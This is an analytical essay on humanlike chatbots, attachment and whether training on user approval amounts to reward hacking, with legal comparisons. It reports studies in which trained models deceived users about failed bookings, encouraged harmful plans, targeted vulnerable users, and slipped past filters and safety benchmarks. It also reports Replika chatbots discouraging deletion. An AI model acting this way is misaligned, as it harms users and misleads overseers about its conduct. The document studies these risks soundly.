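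This late appearance doesn't show that chatbots grow more humanlike as they talk. A behaviour that occurs independently in 10% of replies would first appear after the opening reply in 76% of the five-turn conversations that contain it, because four of the five turns come later. By the same calculation, any behaviour found in fewer than about 48% of replies would usually appear late by chance.

A humanlike reply was more likely when the previous reply was also humanlike, especially for the rarer claims of feelings or a body. This is better evidence that humanlike behaviour builds up during a conversation. Models continue the style of the text before them, so a model may copy its own earlier reply. But the user's questions could produce the same pattern, since a user who asks about the chatbot's childhood in one turn may ask about its family in the next.

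When models answer the same question, differences between their replies come from the models themselves. In *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments*, Ayad and Mitra (2026) gave four models 690 simulated requests to judge who was wrong in a minor conflict, such as a quarrel over a dirty T-shirt at a birthday party. None of the models refused or said that a machine couldn't make such a judgment. But Gemini 2.5 Flash used the first person in 84% of its replies, and GPT-4.1 Mini in only 12%.

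GPT-4.1 Mini nevertheless scored highest for humanlike tone and warmth, so a chatbot might still sound like a friend even if its company cut the word "I" from its replies. Ayad and Mitra argue that asking a chatbot for a moral judgment already treats it as a person, and that its answer reinforces this. But they didn't compare these requests with ordinary questions, so their experiment can't show that the requests made the replies more humanlike.

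### How companies differ under pressure

In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a user keeps trying to form a bond with a chatbot. Claude Sonnet 4 played four user characters, including Ray, a recently widowed retiree who starts with small talk. In most conversations, the character gradually treated the chatbot as a person, became attached to it, depended on it, or did all three. In a comparison group of conversations, the character did none of these.

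The conversations lasted up to 12 turns. Claude Sonnet 4 also graded each reply from 0 (keeping a boundary) to 3 (actively encouraging the bond). In one reply that scored 3, Gemini 3 Flash told Ray that, from its perspective, he was "never 'gone'".

The eight models were all available free in April 2026. The table gives their average scores across all 800 conversations.

| Company | Lower-scoring model | Higher-scoring model |
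|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5: 0.14 | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 0.26 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 nano: 0.39 | GPT-5: 0.40 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 0.80 | Gemini 3 Flash: 0.82 |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 Fast: 0.82 | Grok Fast (older): 0.99 |

Models from the same company mostly behaved alike, whatever their size. Singh and colleagues infer that post-training shapes how a chatbot responds to attachment. This is plausible, and it counts against general training text as the main cause, because companies train their models on much of the same web text. But models from one company may share example dialogues, written rules for their character and ways of collecting ratings, and the results don't show which of these makes Claude more reserved than Grok.

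The user's behaviour mattered too, but much more for some models than others. Combining all three kinds of pressure raised Gemini 3 Flash's score by 0.85 and Claude Haiku's by only 0.02. A company's choices may therefore determine how far a user can pull its chatbot towards a relationship. Singh and colleagues cite work by Lu and colleagues that traced a similar drift inside models to emotional disclosures and questions about the model's nature.

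The size of these differences is uncertain. A second grader, GPT-5.2, ranked the models almost identically, which makes it unlikely that Claude simply favoured its own family. But the highest-ranked model was 7.1 times as encouraging as the lowest by Claude's scores and 2.4 times by GPT-5.2's, which were rarely zero. Combined pressure had a significant effect on six models by Claude's scores and four by GPT-5.2's. No humans graded the replies, and the simulated users kept pressing even when a chatbot resisted, which many real users wouldn't do.

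### The missing experiment

To isolate the effect of ratings, a company would have to train several copies of one model with the same example dialogues, character rules and system prompt. The copies would differ only in their use of ratings:

- one with no ratings
- one with paid annotators' ratings
- one with annotators' ratings and live signals, such as thumbs, hearts and return visits
- one with annotators' ratings and the same live signals, randomly reassigned to different replies.

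The last copy would show whether a change came from users' approval or from more training. The company would need to repeat each run several times, because two runs with identical settings can produce somewhat different models.

Each copy would then talk to the same simulated users for many turns. Researchers would score tone, validation, claims of feelings and bids for a relationship separately, because ratings might increase some and reduce others. Suppose the copy trained with all the ratings claimed to have feelings in 60% of conversations, and the copy trained without any did so in 50%. Ratings would then account for a sixth of those claims. If the second figure were 15%, ratings would account for three-quarters.

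Meta came closest to this experiment when it trained three versions with different weights on hearts. Even the version without hearts was trained on annotators' judgments of helpfulness, so comparing the three could show only what hearts added. If Meta still has those models, it could run AnthroBench on all three to count claims of feelings and attempts to build a relationship, without training new models.

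Researchers outside the companies could investigate part of this question with open models such as OLMo-2, whose developers have released versions from successive stages of training. Running AnthroBench on each version would show whether humanlike behaviour first appears after training on example dialogues or after the later preference training. To test the effect of live signals, researchers would need access to a product that many people use.

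## Whether the feedback loop is reward hacking

Training on user approval is reward hacking when approval rises while the goal it stands for suffers. Meta's misplaced goodbyes fit that description for almost any goal. On present evidence, moderate warmth that people still enjoy after a month does not fit it. Most other cases depend on whose goal counts. The most alarming experiments on models that manipulate people for approval used simulated users.

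### A definition with two policies

In one example of reward hacking, a program playing a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Their definition compares policies. A policy is a complete way of behaving, which for a chatbot means the probability of each possible reply in every possible conversation.

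Each policy earns an average score, J, on the proxy and another on the true goal. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy and lowers the true value. Suppose a company counts hearts but wants its chatbot to solve users' problems, and it can choose between two policies (the figures are invented):

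| Policy | Hearts per 1,000 conversations | Problems solved per 1,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| End with a question | 10 | 700 |
| End with a warm goodbye | 13 | 650 |

The switch to goodbyes gains three hearts and loses 50 solved problems, so hearts are a hackable proxy for solving problems. One such switch is enough to make the proxy hackable, even if every other switch moves hearts and solved problems in the same direction.

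A proxy reward can leave things out and still be safe. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. If its reward covers only the attic, it will prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning both other rooms. If the reward covers the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, the robot will never prefer a worse result to a better one. Roughly, omissions are harmless when together they matter no more than any single thing the reward includes. By this rule, a user who presses the heart without noticing a spelling mistake does little damage, but one who misses a wrong dose of medicine could do a lot.

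This reassurance no longer holds once policies involve chance, as a chatbot's do. Suppose three policies have true values of 10, 6 and 0, and the proxy scores them 10, 3 and 0. Both measures rank the policies in the same order. But a chatbot that follows the best policy in half its conversations and the worst in the other half averages 5 on both measures. Switching to this mixture from the middle policy raises the proxy from 3 to 5 but lowers the true value from 6 to 5. Skalse and colleagues prove that, across all policies that involve chance, a proxy avoids this problem only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true goal does, or in the useless case where one of the two measures gives every policy the same score. Hearts, thumbs and return visits will never match users' interests that closely, so all are hackable.

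A company has a better chance of avoiding reward hacking when it chooses among a finite number of finished versions. Skalse and colleagues found that in this case a proxy can be unhackable without exactly matching the true goal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by requiring that the versions' patterns of behaviour, treated as points in space, not all lie on one line. The simplest A/B test fails this condition because it compares only two versions, and two points always lie on a line. If the proxy and the goal each favour one of the two versions, they either agree or conflict.

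A hackable proxy also isn't necessarily hacked. Skalse and colleagues stress that their condition is "far from a guarantee of hacking", because training may never reach the policies that cause trouble. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict definition, described in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025). The proxy must correlate with the true goal under a reference policy, such as the model before training. It is hackable if the policy that scores best on the proxy does worse on the true goal than the reference policy.

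The two definitions can lead to different conclusions. Suppose the chatbot solved only 600 problems before training, and warm goodbyes were the best possible way to earn hearts. Solving 650 at the end would then be an improvement under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, but hearts would still be hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition because of the pair in the table. A user harmed by a chatbot will mostly care how it compares with the earlier model, while a developer deciding when to stop training also needs to compare later versions with each other.

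### The verdict depends on the goal

Both definitions take the true goal as given. For a chatbot, people could reasonably name at least four goals: the user's satisfaction at the moment of rating, the approval the user would give after seeing the consequences, the user's wellbeing, and the company's revenue.

Suppose a warmer version of a chatbot receives 60 thumbs-up per 1,000 replies and the plain version receives 50. These figures are invented, and the other invented figures below describe the same two versions.

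| Candidate for the true goal | Plain | Warm | Does the switch to warm count as a hack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the chat, out of 100 | 70 | 76 | No |
| Approval of the same chat a month later, out of 100 | 68 | 62 | Yes |
| Wellbeing after a year, out of 100 | 60 | 60 | No, because it hasn't fallen |
| Monthly revenue per user | $2.00 | $2.30 | No |

The chatbot is the same in every row, so two people could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the company's model had hacked its reward. The wellbeing row also shows that a proxy can rise without benefiting the goal and still not count as hacked. A company that spent a year raising its thumbs-up rate this way would have wasted its effort but harmed no one's wellbeing.

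### Models trained on simulated ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025), Williams, Carroll and colleagues created situations in which high ratings conflicted with users' interests. They took Llama 3 8B, which Meta had already trained to be safe, and repeatedly trained it on users' ratings.

The users were also language models, mostly Llama 3 8B and otherwise GPT-4o-mini, and they rated each reply from 1 to 10. The team used the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as examples to imitate and the worst-rated sixteenth as examples to avoid, roughly as if users had given them a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations of four types.

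| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants to drink, gamble, steal or do something else harmful | To encourage it |
| Booking | Wants a flight, hotel, restaurant or event ticket, but the booking tool always fails | To claim success, discourage the booking or carry on as if nothing had gone wrong |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | To leave out the risks |
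| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political view | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original model had almost always behaved well, except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training continued. The same happened with three of Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters.

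In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit wanted to sell medicine from work to pay for lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan clever, advised her on hiding the missing stock, and said it was proud of her and looked forward to celebrating her winnings together. The reply was humanlike as well as harmful, since the model claimed to feel pride and treated the user as a friend. But Williams and colleagues did not measure how humanlike the replies were, so we can't tell from the experiment whether training made them more humanlike or only changed what the model encouraged.

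The booking conversations show that the problem can occur without flattery. A user who can't see that the booking failed will rate "Your flight is booked" higher than an error message. The rating is sincere, but the user would change it after learning at the airport that they had no booking.

### When only a few users are vulnerable

Most people who tell a therapist about a gambling problem don't want encouragement to gamble. Williams and colleagues therefore split the users in the therapy setting into vulnerable users, who rewarded harmful encouragement, and others, who rewarded sound advice. The model saw notes about each user, which described the vulnerable ones as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot.

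Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful plans while treating everyone else properly. This can produce higher average ratings than giving everyone good advice. Suppose ordinary users rate good advice 8 and harmful encouragement 2, while vulnerable users rate them 3 and 9. The average rating is then 7.90 if everyone gets good advice, 2.14 if everyone gets harmful encouragement, and 8.02 if only the vulnerable users get harmful encouragement and the rest get good advice. A company would see its average rating rise by 0.12 and might mistake that for an ordinary improvement.

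How the team chose training examples may also have given the minority extra influence. If good advice to vulnerable users got some of the lowest ratings, many of those conversations would have been in the worst-rated sixteenth, which the model learned to avoid.

The model learned to target vulnerable users even when it wasn't told who was gullible. In a test with equal numbers of vulnerable and ordinary users, the notes mentioned only a favourite colour, which was red for vulnerable users and blue for ordinary ones. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes mentioned gullibility. In another test, no notes distinguished the two groups, so the model had to tell them apart from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with ordinary users, so some of the harm spread to people who hadn't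 rewarded it.

### How the remedies fared

Williams and colleagues first added safety examples to the training. This had little effect on harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when safety examples made up three-quarters of the data. But it improved the models' scores on safety benchmarks, which could give a developer false confidence.

Next, they had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before the model was trained on them. They tried a general instruction, a written set of principles, a five-point harm scale, and a version that turned the rejected conversations into examples to avoid. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best.

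In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. The model learned to discourage users from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter missed many of these replies, although the team had told it to count hiding an error from the user as deception. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter caught most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful by learning from borderline ones that passed.

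Standard tests would not have revealed the problem either. Training often left scores for sycophancy and toxicity unchanged, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original. A test that doesn't include the kind of user the model has learned to exploit will not trigger the behaviour.

The models' written reasoning was also unreliable. When Williams and colleagues asked a trained model to reason privately before replying, it nearly always defended harmful encouragement as good for the user. Such text may not reflect how a model produces its reply. Either way, a company couldn't rely on its chatbot's own explanations to determine whether the chatbot serves users' wellbeing.

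### What simulated users can and can't show

Simulated users gave all the ratings in these experiments, and Williams and colleagues designed the scenarios so that ratings would conflict with users' interests. The booking tool never worked, and simulated users who followed harmful advice had a good experience and then tended to give higher ratings. The results show what training can do when ratings are exploitable, but not how many real users give such ratings or how often. The team argues that a small minority would be enough, so the result depends less on whether the typical simulated user was realistic.

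Two findings from real people make it more plausible that models could exploit users' ratings. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human feedback became better at convincing people that wrong answers were right. In Anthropic's analysis of real Claude conversations, those that risked distorting users' judgment received more thumbs-up ratings than average. Neither finding shows a commercial chatbot picking out vulnerable people.

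Developers have defences that the experiments lacked, such as other rewards, larger safety teams and people who read conversations. The experiments also used small models and at most two turns in the main settings. Training on conversations of up to ten turns was unstable and did not produce noticeably more harm, so slowly building a relationship with a user remains untested.

### What "social reward hacking" adds

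Kirk and colleagues coined the narrower term "social reward hacking" for an AI's use of social and relational cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions in ways that earn short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or better ratings, but harm the user's long-term psychological wellbeing. They compare it to social engineering, in which a fraudster builds trust to obtain money or information. Unlike fraud, social reward hacking can happen without anyone intending to deceive.

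Most of this fits the formal definition of reward hacking. The ratings are the proxy, wellbeing is the true goal, and the social cues are the method. Where the definition fits, the main benefit of the new term is that people don't have to say which goal they mean.

The definition of social reward hacking also leaves out cases that can count as reward hacking under the general definition. A false booking confirmation uses no social cue. Meta's misplaced goodbyes use one, but nobody has shown that a premature "Bye!" harms anyone's long-term wellbeing.

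Conversations with a chatbot can also change the user's preferences. A man might start using a chatbot to practise Spanish for an hour a week. In January, he would rate practice 9 and idle company 2. By June, he has grown attached to the chatbot and would rate practice 3 and company 8. If training turns the chatbot from a tutor into a companion, the true value falls by his January preferences and rises by his June ones. The formal definition doesn't determine which preferences to use, because it requires a goal that is fixed before the comparison starts.

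A researcher can restore a fixed goal by choosing an outside measure, such as the man's wellbeing a year later, and treating the change in his preferences as one of the chatbot's effects. Kirk and colleagues do this by naming long-term wellbeing as the goal, but they also treat the trade-off between present and future selves as unresolved. By June, the man may simply have discovered that he likes company. Books and friends also change people's minds, and we don't call every such change manipulation.

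Kirk and colleagues suggest helping users to recognise patterns in a relationship that they would not endorse on reflection. A company could test for this by showing the man how his use has changed since January and asking whether he is happy with it. His answer wouldn't be fully independent, since the chatbot has influenced him, but the company would learn more from it than from a thumbs-up at the end of a pleasant evening.

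The term also draws attention to chatbots that try to keep users from leaving. Kirk and colleagues report that Replika's chatbots have discouraged users from deleting the app. They connect this with corrigibility, the principle that people should be able to change or shut down an AI system without resistance. A chatbot that makes its user feel guilty about leaving can resist shutdown even if it has no technical ability to prevent it. Users' attachment can have a similar effect even when the chatbot doesn't plead with them, as when users grieve over a companion service that closes.

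### The "Sending Love" sign-off

Meta's chatbot said goodbye to people who had just said hello, because hearts often accompany farewells. Those replies immediately failed the user, so this is reward hacking whether the goal is satisfaction, considered approval or useful help. It is probably also reward hacking if the goal is revenue. Han and colleagues write that such behaviour may improve short-term preference "at the benefit of long-term user engagement", by which they seem to mean "at the expense".

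They report visible hacking only in the version with the highest weight on hearts, because only that version repeated its goodbyes. But a single misplaced goodbye is already a small hack. The share of replies containing "bye" nearly tripled in the moderate version too, and without a count of how many of those goodbyes came too early, it is hard to rule out hacking in that version.

Han and colleagues propose a remedy that addresses this problem. They would give a reply credit for hearts only if it also scored well on helpfulness, instead of adding the two scores. A misplaced goodbye could then no longer offset a low helpfulness score by attracting hearts.

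### The bubbly tone

The same training made Meta's chatbot more cheerful. Han and colleagues mostly describe this as a change of tone, although they also mention "friendliness hacks" that limit how far they can train on hearts. If users pressed the heart because they enjoyed the cheerful replies, the training gave them the momentary satisfaction the heart was supposed to measure, so the tone is not a hack by that standard.

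Helpfulness scores fell at the same time, which would count as reward hacking if helpfulness were the goal. But the misplaced goodbyes and the loss of follow-up questions could explain some or all of that fall. The claim that the cheerful tone is itself a hack will remain unproven until Meta or someone else compares cheerful and plain replies with the same content and asks users about them again after a few weeks.

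### The GPT-4o update

Users in the A/B test seemed to like the update, but OpenAI withdrew it within days of its release and called the launch a mistake. This looks like reward hacking if the goal is approval that users would still give on reflection, although the people who complained may not have been typical users. It is also plausibly reward hacking if the goal is users' wellbeing. OpenAI found that the model fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, but did not count the people affected.

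It is unclear at which stage the reward hacking happened. OpenAI never isolated the effect of adding thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, so other changes may have made the model sycophantic. Skalse and colleagues define optimisation to include any search that tends to move towards policies with a higher proxy score. Choosing a version because users liked it in a test is a search of that kind, so the hacking could have happened in the release decision even if the training reward did not cause the sycophancy.

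Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards to produce a candidate model, which the developer should then validate before release. OpenAI did validate its model, but it treated users' immediate reactions as the deciding factor, and those reactions had also helped train the model.

### Longer companion chats

Two policies in Chai's experiments fit the formal definition. One selected replies only for continued conversation, while the other also selected them to avoid requests for another reply. The first produced longer chats but kept fewer users, and the gap in retention is too large for the margins of error to explain. Conversation length is therefore a hackable proxy for retention.

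Yet both versions kept more users than the chatbot without a reward model. By that comparison, selecting for longer conversations still helped a company that wanted to retain users, though less than it could have.

If the goal is wellbeing, the experiments can't show whether the feedback loop is reward hacking, because Chai didn't measure wellbeing. A long conversation with a fictional character may be time well spent. It is more likely to be reward hacking if the companion prolongs it by making the user feel guilty about leaving, whether the goal is satisfaction or wellbeing.

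### Moderate warmth that lasts

In the month-long British trial, people liked a moderately relationship-seeking chatbot best. The friendlier versions were still rated higher at the end, though by less, and had no measurable effect on wellbeing. Higher ratings with unchanged wellbeing don't meet Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking, which requires the true value to fall. They meet Kirk and colleagues' definition only if the growing attachment in the trial later does harm.

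A policy that pleased everyone else could still have harmed the people whose use became compulsive. An average can't rule this out, as the experiments in which 2% of users were vulnerable show. But possible harm to a minority isn't enough to call the whole preference reward hacking. If people still enjoy a friendly manner after the novelty has worn off, and nothing they care about gets worse, their approval is measuring what it should.

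### When engagement is the goal

Defenders of engagement-driven products can object that the feedback loop isn't reward hacking. If a company wants people to spend more time in its app, a model that achieves this is working as intended. The boat in the racing game hacked its reward because the designers wanted it to finish the race. If they had wanted it to collect power-ups, the circling boat would have been a success. On this view, anyone who dislikes the result should blame the company's choice of objective rather than the model.

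This is correct as a point about the definition. Reward hacking requires a mismatch between what training rewards and what the developer wants, and there is no mismatch if a company rewards engagement and wants it for its own sake. Calling the result reward hacking can also excuse the company, because "hacking" suggests an accident.

But few companies say they want only engagement. Han and colleagues want to give users "utility, delight, and trust", and OpenAI says it cares whether people leave having done what they came for. Critics can hold companies to these statements. If a model raises return visits but leaves people less able to do what they came for, it is reward hacking by the standard of OpenAI's stated goal, even if subscriptions rise.

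The distinction also affects what might fix the problem. A developer whose model is hacking its reward has a reason to repair it, because the behavior is bad for the developer too. Meta, for example, didn't want its chatbot to say goodbye to people who typed hello. When the objective itself is at fault, better reward models make things worse, because they train the chatbot to pursue that objective more effectively. Pressure to change the objective then has to come from customers, staff or the law.

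### How the law treats dependence

China now regulates dependence on humanlike AI as a separate issue. Five government agencies issued interim measures on 10 April 2026, which took effect on 15 July. According to *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, Article 2 covers services for the public in China that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication and offer continuing emotional interaction. This definition is close to what researchers call relationship-seeking, and a service that only says a polite "happy to help" would not meet it.

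Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that the December 2025 draft of China's rules might apply only to AI companions or to nearly all chatbots. The final measures exclude services without continuing emotional interaction, such as automated customer service, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). A general assistant that becomes warmer and remembers its users could still come closer to being covered.

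The measures require safety assessments and steps against addiction, with extra protection for minors and elderly people. Article 13 also requires providers to identify risks to users promptly and respond to them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*. In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) at the law firm Han Kun write that the measures are the first to make inducement through humanlike behaviour the central risk.

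CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI* describes the draft's requirement to remind users that they are talking to an AI when they show signs of excessive reliance, and again after more than two hours of continuous use. The two-hour reminder would interrupt a session that a company selecting models by conversation length would count as a success.

Two hours is a crude threshold, since a novelist trying out dialogue could exceed it without being dependent, and a lonely person could become dependent in 20 minutes a day. Signs of reliance are more relevant but harder to detect, because even researchers confuse attachment with addiction in their questionnaires. A reminder also doesn't change the reward that trained the chatbot, so a provider could interrupt every long conversation and still train its next model to make people want to stay.

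California's companion chatbot law has a narrower aim. In *价值嵌入与程序防御*, 辛 (2026), a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, compares the Chinese draft with the laws of New York and California. 辛 finds that the American approach leaves adults to decide how close to get to an AI and to bear the consequences, and that the law intervenes only to prevent extreme outcomes such as suicide and self-harm. Just Security, an American legal publication, also describes state laws as centred on protecting children and preventing suicide. It argues that the United States should treat emotional dependence as a risk for people of all ages.

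California and China define the true goal differently. Under California's approach, an adult who happily spends five hours a day with a companion has made a private choice, and the law addresses the risk of a crisis. China's approach treats the dependence itself as a possible harm, even if the user gives every conversation a thumbs-up. This would catch more of the cases that worry Kirk and colleagues, but it also gives officials and companies more power to overrule people about which relationships are good for them, when studies have so far found little average harm from a month of moderate use.
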